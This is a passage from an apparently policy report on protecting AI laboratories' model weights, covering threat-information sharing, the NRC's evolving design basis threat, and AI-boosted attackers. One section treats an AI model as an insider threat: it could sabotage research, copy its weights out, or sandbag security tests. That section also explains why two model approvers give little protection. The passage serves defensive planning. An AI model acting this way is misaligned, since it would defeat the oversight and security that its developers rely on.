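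The counts have a similar fault. If most of the lost indicators were useless, losing them did little harm and may have helped, since security teams with too many indicators to read may miss the one they need. None of these figures measures how many attacks the sharing stopped, which is what would justify its cost. The inspector general's finding about missing context is the most damaging, because members can't use an indicator they don't understand, however quickly it arrives.

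### The 2015 Act

Companies also hold information that the government and other companies need, but their lawyers may advise them not to share it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces the legal risk by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the federal government or with one another, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Act also exempts the shared material from public records requests and preserves the legal privilege that protects a company's confidential communications, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*.

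The Act required agencies to write procedures for sharing classified indicators with people outside government who have security clearances, but it doesn't require them to share any particular secret. It therefore does more to help companies share information than to help them receive it.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for months at a time.

| Date | What happened |
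|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The Act expired |
| November 12, 2025 | Congress renewed it through January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | It expired again |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed a renewal through September 30, 2026, which also covered the earlier gap |
| September 2026 | Congress moved the expiry to December 11, 2026 |

The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups argue AI has made renewal more urgent, because attackers can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. Experts whom GAO consulted for a November 2026 report also want a long renewal, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).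 Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to allow a long renewal unless Congress also limits officials' ability to press social media companies to remove speech. The committee may have a new chair in 2027, which could change the law's prospects, according to Starks.

The lapses seem to have done less damage than supporters of renewal imply. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from joining in. His members had already decided to share, so his experience is weak evidence about companies that were still deciding. He also blamed federal staff and budget cuts for a drop in CISA alerts, which renewing the Act would not reverse.

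Daniel wants Congress to renew the law for a few years and use the time to update it for AI. He thinks that its definitions already cover much of what AI companies would share, but that they would benefit from mentioning distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Even a permanent Act would leave a gap in liability protection for group discussions. DHS has set up a new council for talks with infrastructure companies, but its charter omits the protection that members of the previous council had, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC is the health industry's information-sharing center, so it represents companies that want the protection back.

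### What exists for AI laboratories

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Existing centers let companies in one industry exchange warnings and brief the government, and this would be the first to cover a technology instead of an industry. In February 2026 a CISA official, Nick Andersen, said that a draft plan was circulating among agencies and that there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, had argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the existing centers could do the job. Mitch and colleagues also suggest a group for AI developers inside IT-ISAC, since companies might not use a new center they didn't want. Leading AI companies already exchange some information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry association,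 the Frontier Model Forum.

The National Security Agency's AI Security Center, created in 2023, shares threat intelligence and tests networks, but mainly for defense contractors. It is unclear whether a laboratory without defense work could get its help. In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook for voluntarily reporting AI security incidents. CISA removes names before sharing what it learns.

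In June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that gave the NSA a larger role. The NSA's director decides which AI models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, developers may volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. GovCIO Media's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reports that the tests for whether a model qualifies are classified. A developer without cleared staff may therefore learn the result without seeing the tests.

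The order also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which AI developers and providers of essential services share the software flaws that AI finds. Its job is to pool and rank the flaws and coordinate repairs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gold Eagle*). Security experts said the government's promises were overblown, though the program could help organizations decide what to fix first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). In October Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators. CISA, which runs many of the existing channels, had no visible part in it (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

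Governments can also share what their own testers find. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, when it had a different name. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in an OpenAI product that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the product was working in. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That is much faster than most intelligence sharing, partly because the testers had no secret source to protect.

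Britain's AI Security Institute tells developers about the weaknesses it finds in their models. The country's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, runs a scheme called Industry 100, in which companies lend it staff part-time. After security vetting, these staff work beside government analysts and bring back to their employers what they are allowed to share.

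Nearly all of these arrangements concern flaws in software or dangerous abilities in models. As far as is publicly known, none gives a laboratory a government estimate of who is trying to steal its weights and how capable they are. Private briefings may provide some of this information.

Private operators also have to share information with governments. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organization, reports that Anthropic's own monitoring, not an intelligence agency, detected an attack in which the company's model did most of the hacking and people only supervised. AI companies can see how attackers use their products, while agencies may be able to see who the attackers are and what else they are doing.

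The draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, states that private methods may not be enough for some of its requirements. It marks where a company would have to approximate government capabilities and where the government may eventually have to take part. For example, a company trying to screen out a major power's spies can call an applicant's former employers but can't search intelligence files for the applicant's name. Mitch and colleagues propose that the government screen selected laboratory employees the way it investigates people for security clearances.

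### Foreign staff, favored firms and dependence

Normally only US citizens can hold US security clearances, and AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers. If five of the twelve engineers who maintain the storage for a model's weights are foreign, the other seven may know about a danger that they can't explain to those five. Laboratories could respond by favoring citizens for such jobs, which would shrink the pool of skilled applicants.

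Not everyone needs to see the evidence, however. The government could tell a laboratory's managers to prepare for an attacker at OC4, RAND's class for standard state operations, who has recruited one insider. This description would reveal no source, and foreign engineers could design defenses to meet it. Power plants already work from this kind of description. But the laboratory couldn't check the government's conclusion, and might reasonably doubt an expensive recommendation from officials who don't pay for it.

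Classified channels also favor large companies, which can afford secure rooms and already know the agencies. Microsoft and Google have taken part in them for years. A startup with equally valuable weights could be left with only public warnings. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the White House's cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models, but he didn't name them.

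Sharing a secret with fewer companies reduces the chance of a leak. If each company has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 4% with four companies and 33% with forty. This justifies restricting the most sensitive reports, but it is a poor reason to restrict tearlines, which agencies write for circulation. A fair rule would give companies access according to the value of what they guard, much as the NRC applies its strictest threat descriptions to the sites with the most dangerous material. It would also help smaller companies pay for the facilities.

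A laboratory that relies on government warnings is also exposed when the government changes its priorities. The cuts at CISA and the lapses in the 2015 Act happened within about a year of each other. The government's interests can conflict with the laboratory's, too. American agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret so that they can use it for spying, and an official process weighs that benefit against the danger to everyone who runs the software. The government may therefore decide not to warn an operator about a flaw it knows of.

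These are good reasons for a laboratory to keep its own monitoring and buy commercial intelligence. They are weaker reasons to refuse government help, because no private supplier can lawfully do the spying that reveals what a foreign service is planning. A company preparing only for criminals could probably manage without government help, but one that claims to withstand the most capable states would be guessing what those states can do.

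## What happens when attackers change faster than the specification?

An adversary specification goes out of date as attackers change, just as intelligence about them does. It covers a new weapon or skill only after someone notices the change, decides that operators should prepare for it, and gives them time to do so. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has gone through these steps several times since 1979, so its record shows how long they take.

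### How long the revisions took

| Date | Change to the design basis threat (DBT) | What prompted it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | First DBT in the rules | Concern about terrorism and nuclear theft during the 1970s | No single event to count from |
| August 1994 | Truck bombs added, by rule | World Trade Center bombing, February 1993 | 17 months |
| April 2003 | Stronger attackers, by order | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Nearly 20 months |
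| March 2007 | Much the same attackers, by general rule | The same attacks, and an act of Congress in 2005 | Five and a half years |
| October 2019 | None, after a review of drones | Spread of cheap drones | About two years of review |
| June 2026 | None to the attacker, but looser rules for the defense (proposed) | Executive order, May 2025 | 13 months to the proposal |

The delay depends partly on when the clock starts. Counted from the 1983 truck bombing in Beirut, the 1994 rule took almost 11 years.

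The NRC can impose requirements by order or by rule. An order binds particular license holders without a public comment period. A rule also covers future plants, but the NRC must first publish a proposal and answer comments. Five months after September 11, the NRC ordered plants to take interim security measures. It did not strengthen the DBT until April 29, 2003, after analyzing the intelligence, consulting other agencies and the industry, and settling which attackers were the government's responsibility. The DBT orders came no faster than the 1994 rule, because the NRC spent most of the time deciding what to require.

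The four years between the orders and the 2007 rule did little harm to security at existing plants, because the rule mainly took requirements the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already imposed on existing license holders and extended them to a whole class of sites. Plants also needed time to hire guards, build barriers and rewrite their plans. In November 2005, four years after the attacks, the agency announced that it had approved all the revised plans.

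Rules can also stall completely. In February 2026 the NRC abandoned three security rules, including one proposed in December 2007, according to Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026). The 2007 rule concerned an underground waste repository that the United States never built, so the delay left nothing unprotected.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can update the restricted documents that list weapons and other specifics more quickly than the public rule, because the updates don't require a new rule if they fit the public wording. That wording has hardly changed since 2007, but outsiders can't tell whether the restricted description of the attacker has changed.

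### Drones

The drone review shows how a new kind of attack can fail to enter the DBT. The NRC's *Executive Summary for “Technical Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles”* describes five steps for considering a new attacker ability:

1. Staff notice it in routine intelligence reports.
2. They study it in more depth and report to the commissioners.
3. They ask other agencies for information.
4. They analyze how attackers could use it against American nuclear sites.
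5. If the commissioners agree, staff gather outside views, and the commissioners decide whether to add it.

Staff finished the second step for drones in November 2017 and the third in September 2018. In the fourth step, they concluded that attackers could not use drones to exploit any weakness serious enough to lead to sabotage or theft. They also reasoned that a drone's camera would reveal no more than the knowledgeable insider already included in the DBT could. They ended the process at that step, and the summary became public in October 2019.

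In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* (2019), Edwin Lyman accepted that small drones probably could not do major damage by themselves, but objected that they could help attackers on the ground by bringing in extra weapons and explosives, confusing the guards and filming the fight as it happened.

His argument is stronger. An insider can draw a map beforehand but can't follow every guard's movements during a raid. The DBT also limits how much each attacker can carry, and a drone would get around that limit. In the earlier example, the plant had 240 seconds of delay, and guards who needed 180 seconds arrived in time. If drones held them up for another 70 seconds, they would arrive too late, even if the drones damaged nothing. The NRC's technical analysis may have addressed this, but it is classified.

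The Department of Energy, by contrast, issued a new DBT in 2020. Its inspector general had warned in April 2019, in *Low Altitude Airspace Security over Select Department of Energy Sites*, that small drones were becoming better and more common and could aid surveillance, disruption and attack. The department was revising its DBT by November of that year. Whether the new version includes drones is secret.

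Since January 2024, plants have had to report suspicious drone flights within four hours. In the briefing *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Bowers (2024), an NRC security official, said that the agency knew of no specific, credible drone threat to a plant, and that police had judged the flight harmless in every case where they found the pilot. This is limited reassurance, because hobbyists are probably easier to find than people who are hiding. Bowers also suggested that plants identify guard positions vulnerable to drone attack and put nets or cages around important equipment.

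Operators filed 67 drone reports about 28 sites between February 2024 and March 2026, according to *NRC Records* (Moltzen, 2026). None identifies who was flying the drones. At River Bend in Louisiana, guards saw about five drones roughly 100 feet above the reactor building. At Surry in Virginia, officers reported at least eight in one evening, and about two days later a military control tower confirmed another on radar. But 33 of the 67 reports date from eight weeks in December 2024 and January 2025, when drone sightings over New Jersey were national news and people were watching the sky. Some of those may have been ordinary aircraft.

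The NRC's public position has softened without a formal change. In an undated earlier version of *Drones and Nuclear Power Plant Security*, the NRC said it believed that commercial drones then on sale could exploit no serious weakness at a plant. The January 2025 version omits that sentence, stresses how sturdy the buildings are, and notes that guards have no authority to shoot drones down. Plants can still lawfully use nets and cages, which are fairly cheap, much like the vehicle barriers that the NRC required in 1994, so drones, unlike airliners, may be a threat that private guards can reasonably face.

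### When software supplies the skill

Drones changed one tool, but AI may change how skilled an attacker with a given staff and budget can be. RAND's attacker classes, OC1 to OC5, are based on people, time and money, which were a fair guide to skill in 2024 because a difficult attack required experts, and experts cost money.

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. One researcher found the attack working with the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack.

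| | OC2 | The HAWK attack | OC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One capable professional | One researcher | Ten experienced professionals |
| Time | Several weeks | 60 hours of work by the model | Several months |
| Money | Up to $10,000 | About $100,000 | Up to $1 million |

The attack's staffing and duration fit OC2 and its cost fits OC3, but it achieved a result that many specialists had not. This doesn't prove that a thief could do the same, because the researcher worked at the company that made the model, and finding a mathematical weakness in an undeployed signature scheme is very different from breaking into a system. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They could act that quickly because the specification was public and nobody had to replace anything.

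Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm, attributes most of the surge to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which suggests that finding flaws has become much easier while something else still limits their use, perhaps the number of criminals or the work of turning a flaw into a theft. But because the count doubled, a steady share means that attackers exploited about twice as many flaws, roughly 1,400 compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. The count omits flaws that attackers have found and kept to themselves.

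Criminals can also wait for an open-weight model, which its developer cannot withdraw once it is published. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that these models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap holds, whatever a leading closed model could do in July 2026 will be available without safeguards by early 2027. After September 2001, the NRC took about three times as long as this gap to issue its orders.

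### Can an OC2 attacker now do what OC3 did in 2024?

Attackers may well have outpaced the specification in finding unknown software flaws, at least if they have access to the best models. RAND's 2024 estimates for this route were 20% to 40% for OC2 and 60% to 80% for OC3. OpenAI has since judged that GPT-6 Astra reached the company's top threshold for cyberattacks, and a private security firm used Claude to get into OpenAI's code.

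Price may still keep the classes apart. Suppose the cost of a given AI-assisted attack halves every six months. An attack that cost $100,000 in July 2026 would fit OC2's $10,000 budget after about 20 months, in early 2028. If the cost halved only once a year, the attack would fit that budget in late 2029. Nobody has measured the rate for attacks of this kind.

There is much less reason to expect a change for other routes. A model can write a persuasive message to an employee, but it doesn't supply the money for a bribe or the people for an armed break-in. A lone professional with a good model might therefore match OC3 at finding flaws but remain OC2 at nearly everything else, and a single scale can't represent that difference.

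RAND warned in 2024 that its scores described current feasibility and that some might change substantially. Its 20% cutoff for assigning defenses would not reflect all such changes. OC2's score for unknown flaws was already above the cutoff, so doubling it would not change the list of SL2 measures. But if OC2's chance of getting into a network with no outside connection rose from under 20% to 25%, defenses against that route would move from SL3 to SL2.

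Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same five attacker classes in July 2026, so "OC2" means the same budget as before but possibly a more dangerous attacker. A company could therefore install every measure on the 2024 list for a level and still fail to stop the attackers that the level is named for.

A trial could settle much of this. Testers would recruit professionals who fit the OC2 description, give each of them several weeks, $10,000 and a copy of an ordinary company's network, and let a random half use the best available AI models. They would then count how many in each group found and used an unknown flaw that brought them closer to a protected file. With about 24 people in each group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 70%. Their budgets would total at most $480,000 before wages. Results from the group without AI would also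 help check the 2024 estimates. Testers would have to repeat the trial as models improved, and the price of a given model may fall sharply between trials.

### An AI system as the insider

Older specifications assume that an insider is a person. AI laboratories now also give models access to their code and computers, and a model could misuse that access because its training went wrong or because an outsider had tampered with it.

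The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues treats models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the laboratory as a distinct form of insider threat. It contains no measures specific to such models, on the grounds that defenses against states overlap substantially with those needed against models, and leaves the matter to later versions.

Physical controls can help against both spies and the model itself. A hardware limit on outgoing data, for example, slows either one in sending out a copy of the weights. The draft also confines experiments run by AI models to areas outside the enclaves that hold the weights.

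Controls designed for people transfer badly to AI models. The draft's vetting relies on interviews with employees and their references, and on restrictions after they leave, but a model has no former employer to call and no career to lose. Requiring two approvals also protects less when the approvers are models. If each of two people has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, both are corrupt one time in 10,000. If the approvers are two copies of one model with a 1% chance of a hidden fault, a fault in one will usually be in the other too, so the second approval adds almost no protection.

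A specification for this insider could use the familiar headings: how many copies run at once, whether they can communicate, which systems they can reach, how skilled they are and whether an outsider is directing them. Like a DBT, it would not need to estimate how likely an attack is. Laboratories have one advantage over power plants, because they can instruct a copy of the model to attempt a theft, thousands of times if necessary, and see whether the monitoring catches it. But the defense could look better than it is if the model tries less hard in tests than it would in a real theft. Each new model also needs a new specification.

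### Ways to keep a specification current

NRC staff compare the DBT with intelligence once a year. If attackers change at a random time, the next review comes six months later on average, and the operator still has to act on the result.

| Time between reviews | Time to put new measures in place | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 7.5 months | 9 months |
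| 12 months | 1 month | 7 months | 13 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2.5 months | 4 months |

Only the last row gives a time comfortably shorter than Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months, and only if each review produces a decision at once, which the drone review did not. Reviewing more often therefore achieves little unless operators can also respond quickly.

Tying a trigger to an evaluation shortens the wait. The regulator or company decides in advance that if, say, 60% of the OC2 group in the trial succeed, every laboratory at SL2 must adopt specified SL3 measures within six months. Tests on closed models would give early warning about weaker criminals, who would get an open model of similar ability only some months later, but not about a state that builds its own models or steals better ones. The triggers that AI companies already use mostly concern how dangerous their own model would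 be if stolen, rather than how capable attackers have become. An outside body should run the test, because a company that would have to pay for stronger security has a reason to choose one that attackers rarely pass.

A safety margin means preparing for a stronger attacker than the one expected. The Committee to Bridge the Gap, an advocacy group, asked the NRC in 2004 for a DBT that covered the abilities shown on September 11 "with a sufficient margin of safety", and the agency granted only part of its petition. A laboratory that expects OC2 but prepares for OC3 is ready for an attacker with a hundred times the expected budget. If the cost of attacks halved every six months, that margin would last a little over three years. A margin protects against changes that nobody thought to test for, but the laboratory pays for it from the first day.

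Some defenses take so long to build that a company can't wait for a review or trigger before starting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the top security levels to plan buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks now, even if they finish them years later. The SL5 Task Force aims to switch on the full defenses within six months of a decision, which depends on this early work. The money is wasted if the threat never grows, so early work makes most sense for the parts with the longest delays. Triggers suit measures that a company can adopt in weeks, such as tighter access rules. Scheduled reviews are still needed for surprises like drones, because a trigger works only for a change that someone has foreseen.

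Anyone who can revise a specification quickly can also weaken it quickly. Anthropic narrowed its list of attackers eight days before its security standard took effect, and no outside body had to agree. A regulator could allow immediate changes that strengthen the specified attacker, as the NRC's orders did, and require public notice and comment before any change that weakens the attacker.
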